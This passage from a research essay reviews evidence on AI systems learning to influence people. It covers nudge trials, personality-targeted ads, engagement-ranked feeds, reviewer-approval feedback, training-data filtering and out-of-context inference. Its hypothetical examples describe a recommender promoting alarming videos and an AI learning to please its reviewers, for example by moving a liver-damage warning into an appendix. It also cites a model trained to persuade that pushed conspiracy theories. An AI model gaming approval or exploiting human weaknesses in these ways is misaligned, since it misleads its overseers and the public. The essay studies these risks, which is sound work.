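|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Average take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average gain from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median number of people who got each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |

A gain of 1.4 percentage points is small, but a letter with that effect would add 14,000 sign-ups if sent to a million people, and changing the wording costs almost nothing. DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default, so the figure is weak evidence about defaults. Defaults tend to have larger effects, but the nudge units could rarely change them.

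Much of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points probably comes from publication bias. A journal trial of typical size could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, and a result below about 4.4 points would have failed the usual test of statistical significance. If researchers and journals drop most insignificant results, the small trials that remain will show large effects even when their nudges work no better than others. Consistent with this, more than four times as many journal trials had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had only a 10 percent chance of being published. Correcting for this lowered the journals' average to 3.2 points, though with a standard error of 1.9.

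It is less certain how much of the gap this explains. DellaVigna and Linos concluded in the working paper that publication bias could account for all of it, but in the published version they put the share at about 70 percent and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. For example, academics more often approached people in person, which may work better than a letter. The two explanations are hard to separate because in-person trials also tend to be small. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes growing doubts about whether such light interventions can produce meaningful change, because results vary so much between trials.

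DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to guess the units' average effect. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times too high. The median among people who ran nudges professionally was closer, at 1.95 points, presumably because they had seen the results of their own letters.

### Ads matched to personality

Advertisers can also send different messages to different groups. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three campaigns on Facebook that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people who had "liked" a particular page, but not people with a particular personality, so Matz and colleagues used a separate database to calculate the average personality of the people who liked each page. The database contained the Likes of millions of users and their answers to a 100-question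 personality test. Fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for instance, tended to be introverted.

The researchers used only one Like per person to choose their audiences, so the psychological part of their method was a short table of averages. Facebook supplied the records of what each person had liked.

In the first campaign, a beauty retailer showed ads written for extraverts or introverts to women in both groups. About 15 in 100,000 women bought something after seeing an ad that matched their personality, compared with 10 in 100,000 after seeing one that didn't. Matching made no difference to clicks. The third campaign tailored one ad to the average personality of its whole audience. A game company was already advertising to fans of similar games, and Matz and colleagues found that these people were introverted on average. They replaced an ad promising intense action with one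 about winding down after a hard day, and installations rose from 0.32 to 0.37 percent of the people reached.

Eckles and other researchers objected that Facebook's own algorithm could have produced such differences. An advertiser picks an audience, but the platform decides which members of it see the ad, and it favors those it expects to respond. Say that two ads for a solvent are equally good. Keen renovators buy the solvent 1 percent of the time and everyone else 0.1 percent of the time, whichever ad they see. If the algorithm finds a group for ad A that is 30 percent renovators and a group for ad B that is 10 percent renovators, the sales rates are

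A: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 percent

B: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 percent

Ad A looks nearly twice as good as ad B, but only because more renovators saw it.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain these results. The second campaign, for a crossword app, gives some reason to doubt that argument. It matched ads to openness, the taste for novelty over convention. Nearly all of the benefit came from people low in openness, among whom the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the other ad reached 8,926. Facebook clearly didn't deliver the two ads evenly, though this doesn't prove that they reached different kinds of people. Among people high in openness, whom the two ads reached in similar numbers, matching made no significant difference.

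Later work has taken the objection further. *The A-B Test Deception* calls the problem divergent delivery and shows how it undermines comparisons between ads that platforms present as randomized experiments. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a demonstration of the problem in a real advertising test, but still advises advertisers to use these tests if they only want to know which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings. Sellers, unlike psychologists, can profit from the combination of message and delivery without needing to know which one made the difference.

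Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who sees each ad. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain and had a language model rate how well each would appeal to people with different levels of openness. Ads that matched a participant's personality kept a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned that someone might be targeting them. Many definitions of manipulation require the influence to be covert, so ads shown with the warning might not count as manipulation, even though they still worked.

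### How a system learns from clicks

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, rely much more on feedback. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that about 42 million people use X (formerly Twitter) each day and write 400 million posts, of which each person reads a few hundred at most. The system removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and ranks them. Platforms earn money from advertising, so they want to keep people entertained, but that goal is too vague for a program to rank posts by.

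They therefore predict specific actions, known as engagement. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten of these, including whether a user would reply to a post, share it or stay on it for at least two minutes. A simple way to combine such predictions is to add them up:

score = a × P(reply) + b × P(share) + c × P(stay) + …

where each P is a predicted probability and the company chooses the weights a, b and c. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

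A system can use population regularities to exploit a weakness that it doesn't represent. In an invented example, a home-improvement app has two videos about solvent. One explains how to strip a chair safely. The other contains almost no information but warns viewers that the can in their shed is destroying their liver.

| | Times shown | Clicks | Viewers glad they watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stripping | 1,000 | 40 | 36 |
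| Liver scare | 1,000 | 90 | 18 |

The app first shows both videos and records the clicks. After it has shown each about 200 times, the difference between click rates of 4 and 9 percent begins to be distinguishable from chance. The app then puts the liver scare first because it predicts more clicks for that video, records the results and updates its estimates. People who make videos can see their own figures too, so some of them make more scare videos.

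The weakness is that alarm makes people click on things they don't value. The app has no variable for alarm or regret and doesn't have access to the last column of the table, so the weakness appears in its data only as a 9 for the alarming video and a 4 for the other. It would promote a video in exactly the same way if people clicked on it because it was useful. The developers didn't have to know about the weakness, because the app found it by trying both videos on people.

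This version uses only two click rates and no personal data. Real recommenders also learn from each user's history, which can help them find the people most susceptible to a scare. A large one might develop an internal variable that tracked anxiety, if that improved its predictions, but it could raise its click rate without one. The judgment reading of "no human models" withholds models of how people judge and decide, so it would have nothing to remove from the simple app.

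### Engagement and what people say they want

Twitter's feed fits this account in part. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had 806 American users install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, and the researchers used Twitter's data interface to get the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets without knowing which list each came from.

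The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side. When asked whether they wanted to see the political tweets, users rated the algorithm's selections 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so more use didn't mean that they liked the political tweets it selected.

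For tweets of all kinds, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06. The liver scare is therefore typical of some of what the algorithm promoted, but not of the whole feed. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a related study of 715 American users. It compares the values expressed in posts with how far X's algorithm promoted them, and traces the mismatch to conflicts in what users themselves engage with.

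Ranking posts by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets this way. The new list was less angry and less hostile overall, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The study had very few tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

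### Changing the feed

The audit measured reactions to single tweets, while other researchers have changed people's feeds for days or months. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a language model to score posts on X for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, then showed some users more of these posts and others fewer. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Ten days of altered feeds changed it by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

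Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Their 9,386 participants used a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts. One method promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources. Together, the methods reduced the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

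The extension reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. If X's algorithm had already found the posts that kept people on the site longest, outsiders shouldn't have been able to increase their time by optimizing for something else. A system that learns from engagement can evidently miss ways to increase it, so it isn't a perfect detector of human weaknesses. The extension worked only on desktop computers, though, and the effects might be different on phones.

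In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm by randomly assigning users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, users who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

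The accounts people follow may explain the difference. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch. People who later turn the algorithm off keep following the accounts it led them to. But the people who chose the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed. The conservative shift also doesn't have to come from clicks, since Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

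Neither of the two longer experiments shows a lasting change in what people want. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on their assigned feed until they had completed the final survey, and Stray and colleagues ran their final survey while the extension was still working. Someone who sees more hostile posts about Zelensky may also think worse of him without wanting anything new from politics. Effects across a whole platform could be larger, because writers would adapt to a new algorithm, but an experiment on a few thousand users can't measure those effects.

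### A fixed table and a feedback loop

Unlike a recommender, a toxicology AI with a table of how often people keep their windows closed doesn't act on the people in the table or learn how they respond to anything it does. If the table doesn't show that alarming labels sell more solvent, the AI can't discover this by testing such labels.

But a fixed table can contain the results of someone else's experiments. If developers gave the AI the nudge units' records, it could recommend the letter with the largest effect, but it couldn't check whether the letter still worked or correct errors in the table. An AI that had learned about nudges only from the journal trials would predict effects about six times as large as the units got, and would keep predicting them.

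Feedback can also arrive slowly, through people. A nudge unit's staff read the results of one trial before they design the next, while a recommender can update itself automatically. If developers used the AI's recommendations in a labeling campaign and later added the sales figures to its data, they would have built a feedback loop, even though the AI never interacted with a customer.

### Approval as feedback

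Reviewers who repeatedly accept or reject an AI's work could give it the same kind of feedback loop. Suppose they approve 60 percent of reports that mention liver damage on the first page and 80 percent of those that mention it in an appendix. With 50 reports of each kind, the difference would usually begin to be distinguishable from chance. The AI could randomly vary ten layout features across the same hundred reports and learn something about each, as long as their effects were roughly independent.

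At one report a week, a hundred reports would take almost two years, whereas a busy platform collects a hundred clicks almost at once. Developers could remove most of this delay by training a second model to imitate the reviewers and letting the AI practice on it, much as researchers in the British persuasion trial trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion.

The reviewers' decisions have to get back to the AI through training, a stored memory or the text it receives. Freezing the AI and clearing its memory would stop it from learning, but developers could still use the decisions to choose between versions of it. If they tried 20 versions and kept the one whose reports won the most approvals, they would be selecting for whatever pleased the reviewers, including where the appendix was placed.

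A chemist's opinion of a proposed solvent doesn't change its laboratory test results, but people usually decide which proposals to test. If an AI designs solvents and earns a point for each one that passes its safety test, and nothing for untested designs, its score depends partly on which designs people choose to test.

| | Chance that chemists test it | Chance that it passes if tested | Expected points |
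|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking design | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Familiar-looking design | 60% | 20% | 0.12 |

Training would favor the familiar-looking design, although it is much less likely to be safe. The AI would learn what chemists like from a score that appears to measure only chemistry. Developers could reduce the problem by leaving untested designs out of the training signal instead of scoring them as failures, and by choosing some designs to test at random. The odd-looking design would then score 0.5 and the familiar-looking one 0.2.

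## What experiments on withholding training data show about where to draw a line

Changing what an AI is rewarded for controls only part of what it learns. Developers who want it to know a few facts about people without modeling their minds also have to control its training data. The simplest way is to remove the unwanted text before training starts, which researchers have tried with text about biology and medicine.

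### Filtering out a branch of biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models learned from ordinary text, and others from text without documents on dual-use biology, meaning research that could help either medicine or someone planning an attack.

The filter flagged documents containing at least two words from a list, then passed them to a small model that classified their content. The strictest version skipped this second step and removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. Anthropic has described a similar filter for weapons-related text, in which a classifier scores every document.

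On a test that made the models judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biology removed from their training data. The original multiple-choice test was easier to guess on, since picking the longest answer was right 46 percent of the time. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in other subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models whose safeguards were added after the initial training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information explains this resistance. They argue that the absence of information can't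 by itself guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly.

The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering did not stop them from using facts they were given. If a user mentioned that most buyers stop reading a label after two lines, a toxicology AI that was never trained on research about labels could probably still exploit that fact.

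Developers could make use of this limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without sensitive facts and let it look them up in a database only when it works for trusted users. Similarly, the toxicology AI could train without any figures on human habits and receive "four in ten keep the windows shut" in the prompt when it needs to calculate a dose, since it only has to multiply by that figure.

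### Filtering word by word

A chemistry paper might mention that two technicians took off their masks because they couldn't smell anything. A filter that works on whole documents can remove this psychological detail only by removing the chemistry too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. One reason was that the language model GPT-2 had unexpectedly learned basic French from fragments of it in English documents.

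Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology and everything else. A classifier labeled each token based on its context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The most effective version replaced every medical token with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by comparing the computing power that filtered and unfiltered models need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth as much as the filtered one. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, with the unfiltered model needing about one-thirtieth as much. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated an explanation that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Their performance fell slightly in biology,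 the subject closest to medicine, and not noticeably elsewhere.

Filtering depends heavily on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the most aggressive filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, made models worse at everything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge. It discusses methods that steer unwanted knowledge into particular parameters during training so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. These methods can remove some of the unwanted knowledge that models learn from mislabeled text.

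Labels for human psychology would be harder to get right than labels for medicine. A filter for human models should perhaps keep the statistic in "four in ten keep the windows shut because the solvent barely smells" and remove the reason. But in "workers ignored the alarm", "ignored" both reports what the workers did and hints at what they thought. Even a clear boundary is hard to check. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained on historical text. The results were generally consistent with the models' cutoff dates, but the tests couldn't rule out that some later information had leaked into the training data.

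Another problem is how much text a filter would miss. If 10 percent of a 550-billion-token training set reveals something about why people do things, and a filter catches 99 percent of that, 550 million tokens remain. That is nearly twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach a model the biology that had been filtered out of its training data. The comparison is rough, because their text was all on one subject and came at the end of training. But 10 percent is probably too low for ordinary writing, most of which is by people and about people. The share would be much smaller in a training set of chemistry papers.

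### Whether a filter can remove an understanding of people

Filtering training data has worked less well for preventing bad behavior than for limiting scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic and other harmful text before training. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data.

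O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is between knowledge and tendencies, though they didn't test this explanation. A model can be rude without precise information, whereas the details of a laboratory technique appear in only a few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar contrast between science and toxicity, but it cites O'Brien and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

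Adding text to the training data may affect a model's tendencies more than removing text does. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models initially trained on extra material portraying AI systems favorably behaved better than models that had only the usual follow-up training. Most of the benefit came from material added in the last tenth of the initial training.

Understanding people could resemble either kind of target. Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that removed human psychology or behavior from a model's training data and measured the result. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) lists as future work the question of which training data produce an ability to reason about minds. Someone could train two models on the same chemistry and code, give only one of them text about people, and compare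 how well they predict the choices people made in Centaur's psychology experiments.

Studies of ordinary language models offer indirect evidence. Many use the false-belief task from child psychology. In this task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves it to a box. To predict correctly where Sally will look for the marble, a child or a model has to use her belief about its location rather than its actual location.

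Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked for the parts of a 14-billion-parameter model that perform this task. They compared stories about people's beliefs with two kinds of problem that involve no minds. In one, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. In the other, code copies a list and then alters the original, so the copy still holds the old values. Largely the same components detected the mismatch in all three, and the pattern of their effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.90 with their pattern in the code problems.

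Sahin and colleagues then extracted the internal signal for a mismatch from each kind of problem and added it to the belief stories. The signal from photographs moved the model's answers at least as far as the signal from beliefs did (23.2 against 20.9 on the model's own scale of preference), and the signal from code moved them by 15.6. A model might therefore learn much of this mechanism from code even if a filter removed every story about a mistaken person. This is a guess, because this model's training data included plenty of text about people, and it may have learned the mechanism from stories before applying it to code. Sahin and colleagues also leave open whether the model does something extra for beliefs.

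In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), researchers disabled the units in AI models that were most involved in reasoning about minds. In most of their tests, this hurt the models' ability to track which object is in which box more than their ability to reason by analogy. A toxicology AI has to track which chemical is in which tank, so crudely removing its ability to reason about minds could harm its proper work.

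The ability requires a large model and a lot of training text, though. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two families of models at many points in their training. Only models with at least 7 billion parameters and a very large amount of training text performed above chance overall, and they did so late in training. A family trained on about a tenth as much text stayed at chance regardless of model size. The word "thinks" made even the best model more likely to wrongly attribute a false belief to someone who had seen everything.

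People share that bias. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the bias in people is within the range seen across 41 language models, but that people are more sensitive than the models to what a character knows. Patterns in language could therefore explain the bias in people, but not all of their ability to track what others know.

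Understanding people probably combines specific facts with general skills. Facts such as which pages regulators skip resemble the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed, and a filter could probably keep them out. The ability to track what someone has seen looks more like a general skill that a capable model could learn from many kinds of data. Using either to mislead people is a tendency, and the experiments on toxic text give little reason to expect a filter to control it.

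### Piecing together what the filter removed

A model might also infer a missing fact from hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, and no training document named the place. Afterwards, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about French food, without any of the distances in the prompt.

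Other models trained on individual coin flips could tell whether a coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both, but this kind of inference was unreliable, especially when a smaller model had to learn a complex structure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes a related finding that models can describe a behavior they have been learning. An AI trained to win approval might therefore be able to state what its reviewers like without being told.

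The tables for the toxicology AI could contain hints like these. Suppose they show that 10 percent of users keep the windows shut with a strong-smelling solvent, 40 percent with a faint one, and 70 percent with an odorless one. No table mentions smell as a reason, but the AI could easily connect smell with whether people open the windows. It still couldn't tell whether people think an odorless solvent is safe or just dislike the smell of the others. A dishonest seller could use the pattern either way.

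Later research suggests that inference from hints often relies on what a model already knows. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) examines several such tasks in a 12-billion-parameter model. In many cases, the extra training had in effect added one fixed pattern of activity that pushed the model toward a general concept. The researchers hypothesize that the model had the concept before the extra training. GPT-3.5's training data had likewise included a great deal about Paris before the distances were added. If the hypothesis also holds for concepts about people, a toxicology AI trained from scratch on chemistry would have no concept of wishful thinking for the solvent tables to activate, and would have to build one.

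Models don't always generalize from training data the way a person would. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to favor sports teams from coastal states and another to favor Southern teams, using about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both copies' politics changed, but in much the same way, and they became less coherent. The study was small, and the changes may be mostly noise.

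*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from filtered, harmless data. So nobody can yet guarantee that an AI trained only on the permitted tables will know only what is in them.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered in 2021 whether withholding information about people from an AI could help make it honest. In the setup he considered, developers train the AI by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct. It can earn the reward either by reporting the information it has or by predicting what a person would say. If it had no information about people, prediction would be harder, and training might produce honest answers instead.

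Christiano doubted that this would work, because whatever people make reveals something about how they think. A childproof cap on a can of solvent shows that adults worry about children and that children can't press and twist at once. A chemical database shows which properties chemists cared enough to measure. An AI that predicts people's answers can use such clues, while an honest one may have no use for them, so the clues could favor prediction over honesty. A long list of training questions with approved answers also shows how people describe the world.

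His broader worry was that this was security through obscurity, because the developers would be relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from a system that kept getting better at finding patterns. He granted that a moderate leak might be harmless, but he preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well.

One reply is that partial ignorance may be enough for a system of limited ability. In the milder of his two descriptions, Hubinger claimed only that STEM AI would be much less able to trick people. A toxicology AI that needed years of solvent data to notice the effect of smell would fit that claim. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that some models are weak at combining facts without writing out the steps. Models were told that two people were born in the same year, and told the birth year of one of them, and had to give the other's. No model with 8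 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training did reliably better than a one-in-three guess. The prompt contained all the facts, which should have made the task easier than combining facts scattered through training data.

This covers only small models that don't write down their steps. The problem is easier for a system that can write out one inference and then read it back. The domain-restricted AIs in the proposals are also supposed to be extremely good at science.

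The reply to Christiano depends largely on how well filtering works as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective with size, the opposite of what his worry would suggest, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model learned from the few passages that slipped through or from examples in a prompt.

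### Four rules for the toxicology AI

Suppose a regulator wants three figures for a new paint stripper: the average dose, the dose to the most exposed users, and the effect of a better label. The rule its developers follow determines which of these the toxicology AI can provide.

| Rule | Average dose | Most exposed users | Effect of a better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only published rate tables | Roughly | Usually not | Only if published |
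| No individual-level records | Yes, with the right tables | Only if someone tabulated them | Yes, from trial averages |
| No response data or belief questionnaires | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any data, then test the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Only published rate tables.** People can read every table before the AI does, which makes this rule easy to enforce. The cost is that separate averages hide which habits go together. Say that the four in ten users who keep the windows shut breathe 2,000 milligrams of vapor per cubic meter for four hours, and the rest breathe 200 for one hour. An AI that knew only the average concentration (920) and the average time (2.2 hours) would multiply them and get 2,024. The true average is

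0.4 × 2,000 × 4 + 0.6 × 200 × 1 = 3,320

milligram-hours per cubic meter, or 64 percent more. The users with closed windows get 8,000, and nothing in the two averages would reveal it.

Yet the rule restricts the form of the data regardless of how someone could use it, so it lets through the facts most useful to a manipulator. Anyone could still publish that most buyers stop reading after two lines, or the result of a trial that moved the liver warning. Someone with enough detailed tables can even reconstruct the individual records.

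A rule against individual-level records still lets developers commission new tables, such as one that gives hours of use separately for open and closed windows. With that table, the AI gets exactly 3,320. It still can't answer questions that nobody anticipated, such as one about people with asthma who strip furniture every weekend. A separate program could process the diaries and return only doses, though this would take somewhat longer.

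The rule protects privacy and makes it harder to deceive particular people, such as the AI's reviewers. It protects the public much less, because personal details added little in the British persuasion trial and the rule would still allow averages on inattention and on responses to labels.

**No response data or belief questionnaires.** This rule lets the AI keep its diaries, so it can find the most exposed users. But it can't predict how a new label would change their habits. The loss is smaller than it looks, because the AI can still work out the average concentration for any share w of users who keep the windows shut:

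average = 200 + 1,800 × w

If a separate team measures how the new label changes w, the regulator can enter the new figure without the AI having to learn what influenced people.

Some evidence suggests that the excluded data matter. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned records of people persuading each other into training environments, and even small models became significantly more persuasive in them. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that further training on harmless persuasion made a 7-billion-parameter model try to persuade people of conspiracy theories in 59 percent of cases, up from 23 percent. The experiment doesn't show that these attempts would have worked.

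However, permitted data can include hidden responses, as the EPA's ozone diaries do. To exclude the figure on unread labels, the developers would also have to ban statistics on inattention. A rule about data files also doesn't cover what the AI learns from its reviewers' approval.

Another rule is to withhold no training data and judge the finished AI by whether it can predict or steer people. Banning prediction would go too far, since estimating how many users will open a window is part of the AI's job. The test therefore has to measure steering, such as whether the AI can choose a label that makes people buy a solvent they would otherwise reject.

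Good tests of reasoning about minds are hard to build because both passing and failing can mislead. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that models can pass several popular tests by using shortcuts. Sahin and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 percent on stories chosen to be difficult, which does little to show that it can't follow ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and reaching them the way people do. For safety, matching the answers matters more, as it did with Centaur.

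Testers would also have to give the model facts that a user might provide, since a model that is harmless on its own may do well with a page of market research in its prompt. They would need to keep the results out of training, or the test would become a source of response data.

An AI that fails is hard to repair. Rathi and Radford compared their token filter with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. In the largest models, an attacker needed one-thirteenth as much text to restore the removed knowledge as to restore what the filter had kept out. The developers might therefore have to retrain the AI from scratch on less data, and would then need one of the stricter rules anyway.

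A cautious developer could exclude response data, belief questionnaires and statistics on inattention from training, supply usage figures only when a calculation needs them, and test the resulting model. The test would still be necessary because no experiment has yet shown how much a capable model can work out about people from the remaining data.
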